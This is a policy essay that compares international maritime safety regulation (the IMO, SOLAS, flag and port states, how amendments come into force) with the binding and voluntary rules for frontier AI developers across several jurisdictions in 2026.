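# Binding International Safety Standards for Frontier AI Developers: What the Maritime Model Offers

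## Why ships and AI developers raise the same problem of jurisdiction

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract, whereas older systems did one job. These companies operate in many countries, whose safety laws differ. Merchant shipping has faced the same problem for far longer. Governments responded with treaties, most of which they now negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency in London. They enforce these treaties themselves, on ships in their own registers and foreign ships that enter their ports.

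Suppose that a company incorporates in State A, trains a model in a data centre in State B, and sells access to users in State C. Suppose also that a shipowner in State A registers a tanker in State B and sends it to deliver oil in State C. If the model helps someone break into a hospital's computers in State C, or the tanker spills its oil on a beach there, the people who trained the model or maintained the hull answered to governments other than the victims' own. State C can pass any law it likes, but its officials did not oversee the work in the data centre or the shipyard.

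The UN Atlas of the Oceans' *International Maritime Organization* describes ships whose ownership and management span many countries. These ships spend their working lives moving between jurisdictions, often far from the country where they are registered.

### What separate national rules leave open

Even if each of the three states has a sensible law, the laws together may leave a gap. State A's law might cover only what the company sells at home, State B's only the data centre's power and water, and State C's only the finished product. Nobody then has a duty to examine the model while the company is training it, or while its own staff are using it before release. The tanker can escape inspection in the same way if State A regulates only ships on its own register, State B keeps a register but employs no surveyors, and State C inspects only ships that come into port.

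National rules can also conflict. Maritimeducation's *International Maritime Organization (IMO)* gives an example in which one nation might require steel lifeboats and another glass-reinforced plastic ones, so a ship trading with both would have to pay for both kinds. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if State A ordered it to keep every user's conversations for a year, so that investigators could trace misuse, and State C ordered it to delete them after a month.

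States also face pressure to undercut one another. A state that charges less and inspects less can attract business from stricter ones, and Maritimeducation warns of lax states becoming havens for sub-standard ships. Registers that owners choose for low costs or lax rules are known as flags of convenience. State B might likewise soften its AI law to win a data centre, and State A might soften its own to keep the company. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the strength of the pressure depends on how easily a business can move. A shipowner can change registers largely by paperwork, but a developer would have to move engineers, chips or a headquarters, so the pressure may well be weaker for AI.

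A common standard can resolve conflicts between states' rules sooner than it can stop undercutting. Two states that adopt the same lifeboat rule end their conflict immediately, whatever other states do. Undercutting stops only when the states owners might move to have also adopted the rule and enforce it.

### Flag, port and coastal states

The law of the sea starts by establishing which government is responsible for each ship. Its main treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), gives the leading role to the flag state, the state where the ship is registered and whose law governs it.

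IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions* reproduces articles under which every state sets its own conditions for registering ships, though there must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. A ship may sail under only one flag, and a ship that switches between two for convenience may claim neither nationality. On the high seas, the waters beyond every state's coastal zones, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, except in cases that treaties spell out.

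In return, the flag state must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and must ensure that the officers are properly qualified. It must arrange an inquiry when one of its ships is involved in an accident on the high seas that kills foreigners or seriously damages another state's ships or the marine environment. Its safety measures must also conform to "generally accepted international regulations", a phrase that ties the broad duties in UNCLOS to the detailed technical rules that governments write elsewhere, chiefly at the IMO.

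A port state is one whose port a foreign ship enters. While in port, the ship is on that state's territory, and inspectors can board it. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. If inspectors find defects, they can delay or detain the ship until the owner fixes them. A coastal state is one whose waters the ship passes through, whether or not it calls there, and the state's authority generally weakens with distance from the shore.

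In the invented example, State B is the tanker's flag state and State C is its port state. State A has the smallest formal role, even though the owner lives there.

The AI developer is harder to assign to one state than the ship. Its home state, the counterpart of the flag state, is the one with the strongest legal hold over it through incorporation, headquarters or the place of training. In the example, that could be State A or State B. The market state, where a foreign developer offers its models, is the counterpart of the port state, and here it is clearly State C. Coastal states have no obvious counterpart. Ships and AI developers therefore raise the same problem of jurisdiction, but shipping has settled part of it because UNCLOS allows each ship only one flag. No treaty identifies a single home state for an AI developer.

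### Binding rules, voluntary rules and the IMO

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that consent to it. Signing alone is often not enough to bind a state. IMO's *Conventions* explains that most treaties with many parties let a state sign first and ratify later, which gives it time to pass any laws it needs at home. "Convention" is a common title for such a treaty.

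A binding standard is a safety requirement that a developer, shipowner or state is legally obliged to meet, whereas a voluntary commitment is a promise without that legal obligation. The IMO produces both, in the form of treaties and hundreds of recommendations. A treaty usually reaches a shipowner in two steps. First the state accepts the treaty. Then, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to write the treaty into national law before it can apply it to ships under its flag. A government that ratifies a treaty but never passes that law breaks its commitment to other governments and changes very little for ships' crews.

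The IMO is more like a standing conference with a secretariat than a police force. It has 176 member states and around 300 international staff, for an industry that carries more than 80 per cent of world trade. It looks after more than 50 conventions and agreements, which its members negotiate and revise in committees of government delegates. The IMO states: "The Organization itself has no powers to enforce conventions." Governments, not the IMO, inspect ships and set the penalties. The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) points out that the IMO is not the custodian of UNCLOS either.

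The IMO has some power to check on its members. Since 1997 it has vetted how states train and certify seafarers. It also audits how well states carry out the main IMO treaties. These audits were voluntary at first and, according to the IMO, became mandatory on 1 January 2016. In both cases the IMO examines governments and leaves the ships to them. Proposals for an International AI Organization would copy this arrangement.

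### From the Titanic to the Law of the Sea Convention

Governments were writing treaties on collisions, signalling and the measurement of ships well before 1900, but they would not accept a permanent body to look after those treaties. A conference in Washington considered one in 1889 and rejected it. IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* attributes the rejection to the shipping industry's distrust of any attempt to control it, a motive that nobody stated openly at the time.

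The Titanic sank in April 1912, killing more than 800 passengers and 688 crew, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. British law set the minimum number of lifeboats by a table from 1894, which the Titanic Inquiry Project's *British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry* describes. The table used a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size, and took no account of how many people were on board. Every ship above 10,000 tons, however large, had the same minimum of 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower them.

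The Titanic measured more than 46,000 tons and had about 2,200 people aboard. According to the Titanic Inquiry Project, it carried 14 lifeboats and two emergency boats in davits, plus four collapsible boats, with room for 1,178 people. The 16 boats in davits matched the number in the table exactly. On that count the owners had obeyed the rule, which was eighteen years old and made for smaller ships.

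Delegates from 13 countries met in London between November 1913 and January 1914 and divided the work among six committees on matters such as radio, ship design and ice warnings, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. They produced the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which required passenger ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board.

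The 1914 Convention on Safety of Life at Sea never came into force. Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, report that many countries, including the United States, suspended ratification when the First World War began, and that the convention did not take effect on 1 July 1915 as planned. Fifteen years after the London conference, The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) complained that only a few signatories had ratified the convention and that none of those enforced all of it. The magazine was arguing for a new treaty and had reason to be harsh about the old one, but Phillips and Sirkar's account supports its main point.

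Governments adopted new versions of SOLAS in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version is the current one. Its parties can update it by tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds them unless enough object by a set date.

In 1948, a conference in Geneva adopted the convention establishing the IMO as a permanent body. (Until 1982 it was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization.) The convention needed 21 states to join before it took effect, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. That took ten years. Some governments feared interference with their own shipping industries, and others thought the few countries that dominated shipping had written the text for their own benefit. Egypt and Japan brought the total to 21 when they joined on 17 March 1958.

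Many members had by then attached declarations to their acceptance that confined the new organisation to technical and nautical matters. Several hinted that they would leave if it took up commercial matters. Its convention described its functions as "consultative and advisory", and that wording stayed in force until 1984. States had been slow and rather reluctant to create the organisation, which first met in January 1959, seventy years after the refusal in Washington.

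That narrow remit grew after another accident, the tanker Torrey Canyon's spill of 120,000 tonnes of oil in 1967. In the following years the IMO's members agreed measures against pollution and treaties to compensate its victims, and in 1975 they voted to add the prevention of marine pollution to the organisation's purposes. States adopted UNCLOS in 1982, and it came into force in 1994. By then UNCLOS divided authority over ships among states, and the IMO's conventions set out what makes a ship safe.

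### A rule, a check and a cost

An international safety regime needs an agreed rule, a way to check whether people follow it, and a penalty for breaking it. Each of these has been missing at some point in maritime history. The Titanic's owners met the lifeboat requirement, but it was too low. In 1914, delegates agreed on a much better rule, but most governments failed to put it into effect.

In modern shipping, the IMO's members agree the rules, flag states and port states check compliance, and a ship that inspectors detain earns nothing while it waits. The Atlantic Council brief argues that states and companies largely comply with IMO conventions, partly because safer practice benefits everyone and partly because any ship calling at a port may face an inspection. It also describes a growing "shadow fleet" of tankers that avoid Western ports, where inspectors usually apply the rules in full.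 The same rules cover these tankers, but they are rarely inspected and so rarely detained.

Like the maritime regime, a regime for frontier AI would need a written standard that developers in every state must meet, inspectors with enough access to those developers to check whether they meet it, and a penalty large enough that ignoring the standard costs more than meeting it.

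## The rules that bind frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

Several governments now have binding safety laws for frontier AI developers, but no treaty on AI is yet in force. The laws overlap a good deal, partly because legislators copied from one another. They differ most in their penalties.

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in California and annual revenue of $10 billion. It trains one general-purpose model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in every jurisdiction covered below. An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation, and the number used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Legislators like to use this number as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

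### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The invented model's training used twenty times that many. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin during training. Because the developer is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

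The developer must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. It must also meet the requirements for smaller general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, following a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

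Much of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this another way. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

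These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, the maximum is $300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

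All of this applies only if the developer places the model on that market. A model used only in-house generally falls outside the Act, however capable it is. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is one area where American state law goes further.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which the Illinois governor signed in July 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place their main duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from California and New York.

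The central duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before final passage, sets out what the framework must cover. The developer must describe the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, how it tests for them, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

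These laws all let the developer choose the thresholds. The state can penalise a developer for departing from its published framework or for making materially false statements about it. A similar lifeboat law would let each shipowner decide how many boats to carry, as long as the owner published the number and kept to it. Publication puts some pressure on developers to choose well, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare frameworks, but a weak framework may be legal if the developer follows it.

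The duties also cover models that are never released to the public. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted law, *Public Act 104-0538*, requires developers to review their risk assessments and safeguards before they release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. The engrossed bill also requires them to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California has a similar duty.

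California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In California and Illinois the limit drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the Illinois duty starts in January 2028, but a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says January 2027. The engrossed bill supports the earlier date, because it delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but gives no later start for incident reports.

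Illinois is also the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) treats the audit as a requirement that neither New York nor California has.

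From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a little like registering a ship, but the engrossed bill does not require an inspection of the model before the developer can file.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $3 million in under three hours. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a public lawsuit by a state attorney general would also do damage, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a valuable release.

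### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's rules apply based on the type of service and its effect on the public, and have no compute threshold. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the accompanying national standard, developers test their models for a long list of risks, many of them about political content, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in China.

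A developer that breaks the measures faces penalties under other laws. For example, the Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst failures, and regulators can suspend the service. Separate rules give most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These rules may not apply to the invented developer, which might stay out of mainland China, as OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, have done with their chatbots.

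South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as in the American states. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a developer that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the breach. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

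The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, though general laws on data protection and online safety still apply. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many of the leading models before release by agreement with the developers, who could refuse access without breaking any law on frontier AI.

### Where one compliance file would do

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Testing | First incident report | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
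|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial tests | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No annual audit; the code expects outside evaluators in most cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Under the developer's own framework | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
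| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Under the developer's own framework | 72 hours | No annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | Under the developer's own framework, from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | No compute threshold; public services that could shape opinion | Security assessment against a list of content risks | 1 to 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | No frontier-safety audit | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of the service |
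| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | No fixed deadline | None | 30 million won |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary | None specific to frontier AI | None | None specific to frontier AI |

The hypothetical developer could reuse much of its paperwork across jurisdictions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists what the California, New York and EU laws commonly require: transparency reports, model descriptions, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. One good file on the model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and cybersecurity would supply most of the content for all three. It would also be usable in Illinois and cover much of what South Korea requires.

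Lawyers disagree about how consistent the American rules are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and calls the result a de facto national standard. WTOP News cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market and around 20 per cent of the population. The frontier laws share thresholds and a framework duty, so "substantially harmonized" fits them better, though "patchwork" is a fairer description of state AI law as a whole, which also covers hiring, lending and children's safety.

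A single file would not meet some other requirements. The EU's copyright policy and training-data summary have no equivalent in the state frontier laws, and a test for catastrophic risk would not satisfy a Chinese regulator checking political content. Incident reports are a bigger problem because the laws define incidents differently. The EU code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California and Illinois, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that hurts nobody.

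These differences rarely force a developer to break one law to obey another, unlike the steel and plastic lifeboat requirements, which would have. A developer can commission the Illinois audit, run the EU's tests and use the shortest deadline everywhere, though doing so costs money.

The developer cannot satisfy one regulator just by showing it another's approval. The engrossed Illinois bill accepts compliance with other rules only if they are federal and match its own requirements on incident reports and audits. No such federal rules exist yet. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer with a similar safety protocol meet one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The law that Illinois enacted came from a different bill. Incident reports might not reach foreign regulators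 either, because the engrossed text lets Illinois officials pass them to the federal government and to state agencies but does not mention regulators abroad.

### Federal action in the United States

The US federal government has no comparable law. It has relied on voluntary agreements and, in one case, on export controls.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to evaluate models before release and study them afterwards (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). President Trump issued an executive order on AI in June, and by early August his administration had finished a framework for vetting new frontier models but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only a select group of companies would know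 the details, and they could choose whether to take part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model has met the standard or how demanding it is.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed what he called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Some coverage calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the document under the first name, while the second is the title in its text.

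The companies promise four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

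That is more specific than many corporate promises, and the outside assessment resembles the Illinois audit. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and the passages quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* contain no compute threshold, deadline or penalty. The signatories leave open the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord in many ways as a path to self-regulation. The accord does not change the invented developer's legal obligations, whether or not the developer signs.

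The government had also used compulsion in June, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict which goods and technology may go to foreign buyers, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of them unprecedented. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks before restoring access. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers.

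Weeks without sales of a leading model probably cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, so the federal government has a penalty that companies would take seriously, but no public rule governing its use. Nolan describes the administration as restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency. A developer cannot easily prepare for a standard it has not seen, and a foreign government cannot judge whether officials applied it for safety or for commercial advantage. The state laws, by contrast, set out public duties but carry small fines.

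Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). It also had not pre-empted (overridden) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order of December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

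Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state law. Until a court or Congress decides otherwise, the hypothetical developer would be unwise to ignore its duties under California, New York or Illinois law.

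The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to a national standard. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026, and it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original text would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces this with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

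The change matters to developers because a federal ceiling would give them one set of rules, whereas a floor would let Illinois keep an audit stricter than the federal one and let other states go further. The change also leaves open who decides which of two laws is more protective, when one might require faster reports and the other a more thorough audit.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. It would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

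### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty specifically about AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed.

The convention obliges states to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt laws or other measures in proportion to the severity and likelihood of harm (Newsbeast, *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*), and must take specific steps to protect elections and democratic institutions. The convention has no compute threshold, required test or deadline for reporting incidents. A government could comply fully without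 having a rule on models that help someone make a biological weapon, unless it decided that its general duties called for one.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. The treaty places this duty on the state, although Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* describes businesses as obliged to manage the risks themselves. If a ministry hired the invented developer to screen benefit claims, the convention would apply in full to that work, while the rules for the developer's sales to ordinary customers would depend on the state's choice. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that nobody can yet use, so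 it would barely apply to a frontier model in training.

The convention is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), citing the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports that in September 2026 only the EU had deposited one. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Once both conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if the remaining ratifications had come by the end of that September, it could not have bound anyone before 1 January 2027.

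In the meantime, signatories have a weaker duty under the general law of treaties not to act to defeat the convention's object and purpose. Portfolio suggests that governments may be slow to ratify because signing already brings them credit for supporting the treaty, while ratification can require a vote in parliament. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties would interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

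## How a shipping rule becomes binding and how it is updated

The Council of Europe's convention cannot take effect until enough governments ratify it. Most SOLAS amendments avoid this problem through tacit acceptance, so IMO members can update rules on ladders, fire doors and radios without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve them. These amendments still take at least 18 months from adoption to take effect, which is a long time in AI.

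### From a proposal to national law

A recent rule on pilot ladders went through all the usual steps. Pilots are local navigators who guide ships in and out of port, and they often board by climbing a rope ladder up the side of a moving ship. DNV's *Why pilot transfer arrangements are critical to maritime safety* cites surveys by the International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA), which rated about 14 per cent of more than 5,000 reported transfers in 2025 as unsafe.

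In November 2022 the Maritime Safety Committee, where governments decide on ship-safety rules, agreed to revise the SOLAS regulation on pilot transfers. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 106), 2-11 November 2022* (2022) gives 2024 as the target for completion. The committee left the drafting to a sub-committee on navigation, communications and search and rescue, which completed a text in June 2024. According to Riviera's *IMO updates pilot transfer arrangements to improve safety*, the main committee approved it that December. IMPA's *The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization has approved* reports that some last-minute changes came from the pilots, working with Maritime New Zealand, a government regulator, and International Registries, Inc., which runs the Marshall Islands' ship register.

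An approved amendment must still be adopted. Article VIII of SOLAS, reproduced in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, sets out the procedure. The IMO's Secretary-General must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it for adoption. At least one-third of all parties must be present for the vote, and two-thirds of those present and voting must support the amendment.

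Governments adopted the pilot rule on 26 June 2025. It enters into force on 1 January 2028, according to IMO's *Amendments to Chapters II-2 and V of the International Convention* (2025), and most ships with older equipment have until their first survey on or after 1 January 2029 to meet the new design standards.

Each government also has to put the rule into its own law. Singapore will do this through its Merchant Shipping (Safety Convention) Regulations, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Resolutions adopted by the 110th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2025). South Africa has placed treaty text in a schedule to its shipping statute, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951).

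The process takes just over five years from the decision to revise the rule to its entry into force, and nearly half of that time comes after the vote. Shipowners can follow the revised rule sooner, and the IMO has issued a circular on voluntary early implementation, but nobody has to comply before 2028.

### Silence as consent

Amendments to SOLAS used to take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them, a procedure called express acceptance. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but IMO records that none received enough acceptances to enter into force. So in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that incorporated all six.

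A government could delay an amendment without opposing it, simply by not getting round to accepting it. Amendments also became harder to bring into force as more states joined the treaty, because each new party raised the number of acceptances needed to reach two-thirds. Changing a convention often took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing has agreed. Once the committee adopts an amendment to the technical parts of SOLAS, the parties normally have two years to object. A two-thirds majority of those present and voting can choose a different period, but not one shorter than a year. The amendment fails if either of these groups objects in time:

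- more than one-third of the parties; or
- parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.

Otherwise it counts as accepted and enters into force six months later. It therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption to enter into force, and 30 by default. Counting the six months of circulation before adoption, the minimum is 24 months.

Under Article VIII, a government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, even if the amendment succeeds. However, the other parties no longer have to honour its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers, so owners of ships under its flag could face questions in foreign ports that their competitors avoid. A government that needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if two-thirds agree, and the other parties must still honour its ships' certificates in full.

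Tacit acceptance does not apply to changes to the treaty's articles or to the chapter of general provisions, which still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. It also cannot bring a rule into force if governments will not adopt it. Talks on the shipping emissions framework, for example, failed again in late 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

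Governments tend to settle their differences on ordinary safety matters before the vote. In May 2026, delegations from 125 parties unanimously adopted a package of SOLAS amendments, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*.

### Why amendments often take longer than 18 months

IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The pilot rule will take 30 months, partly because the committee tries to bring SOLAS amendments into force together every four years.

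The cycle's dates are 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. Under IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), an amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates should wait for the next. The May 2026 package narrowly met the deadline for 2028. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, after that deadline, so an ordinary amendment adopted there would wait until 1 January 2032.

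The guidance allows exceptions to the cycle, for example after a serious accident that is likely to recur across much of the world fleet. The committee has also not always kept to the cycle. In November 2022 it adopted fuel safety amendments that were expected to enter into force on 1 January 2026. Codes on dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes have their own schedules. The committee adopted changes to the bulk cargo code in June 2025 that enter into force on 1 January 2027, a year before the pilot rule from the same meeting. But no exception can shorten the 18-month minimum, because it is in the treaty.

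The four-year cycle suits ships because builders and owners can plan for one set of changes, and a hull may stay in service for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so they would gain much less from waiting four years between rule changes.

### Goals and detailed rules

A goal-based standard states the result that a design must achieve and leaves at least some of the method open, while a prescriptive standard specifies the method. For example, "everyone on board must be able to leave a sinking ship safely" is a goal, and "carry 16 boats under davits" is a prescription. The Titanic's owners met the boat requirement, but it was no longer enough to ensure that everyone could leave safely.

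The new pilot rule combines the two. Its goal is that pilots can board and leave safely in all seagoing conditions of draught and trim (how deep and how level the ship sits in the water). The technical requirements are in a separate performance standard. Lloyd's Register notes that performance standards were previously only recommendations but are mandatory under the new regulation. Later changes to the standard must go through the treaty procedure in Article VIII, so changing a detail about a ladder takes as long as changing the goal.

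Governments delegate more of the construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers. They set the goals, and classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for ships and survey them, write the structural rules. IMO auditors then check those rules against the goals. In May 2026 the committee approved an audit of rule changes that 14 societies had reported for 2022 to 2024, and confirmed that all 14 still complied. It also accepted that an Indonesian society had corrected ten earlier failings, though one government disputed how the society had handled its wave data.

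This arrangement lets a classification society change a detailed rule without a treaty amendment. That is faster, but governments check the changes only afterwards, and a change from 2022 could have been in use for more than three years before they approved the audit. That delay may be tolerable for hull steel, but an AI auditor on the same timetable would still be reviewing tests for models that developers had long since replaced.

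### The code for autonomous ships

Governments can also gain time by starting with a voluntary code and making it binding later. They are doing this with the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which covers cargo ships with little or no human crew. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes it as a goal-based code that aims to make these ships as safe as conventional ones.

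The committee adopted the code in May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussion and trials. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code. Until 2028, governments are to gather experience with it. They then plan to draft a mandatory version and a new SOLAS chapter, adopt them by 1 July 2030 and bring them into force on 1 January 2032.

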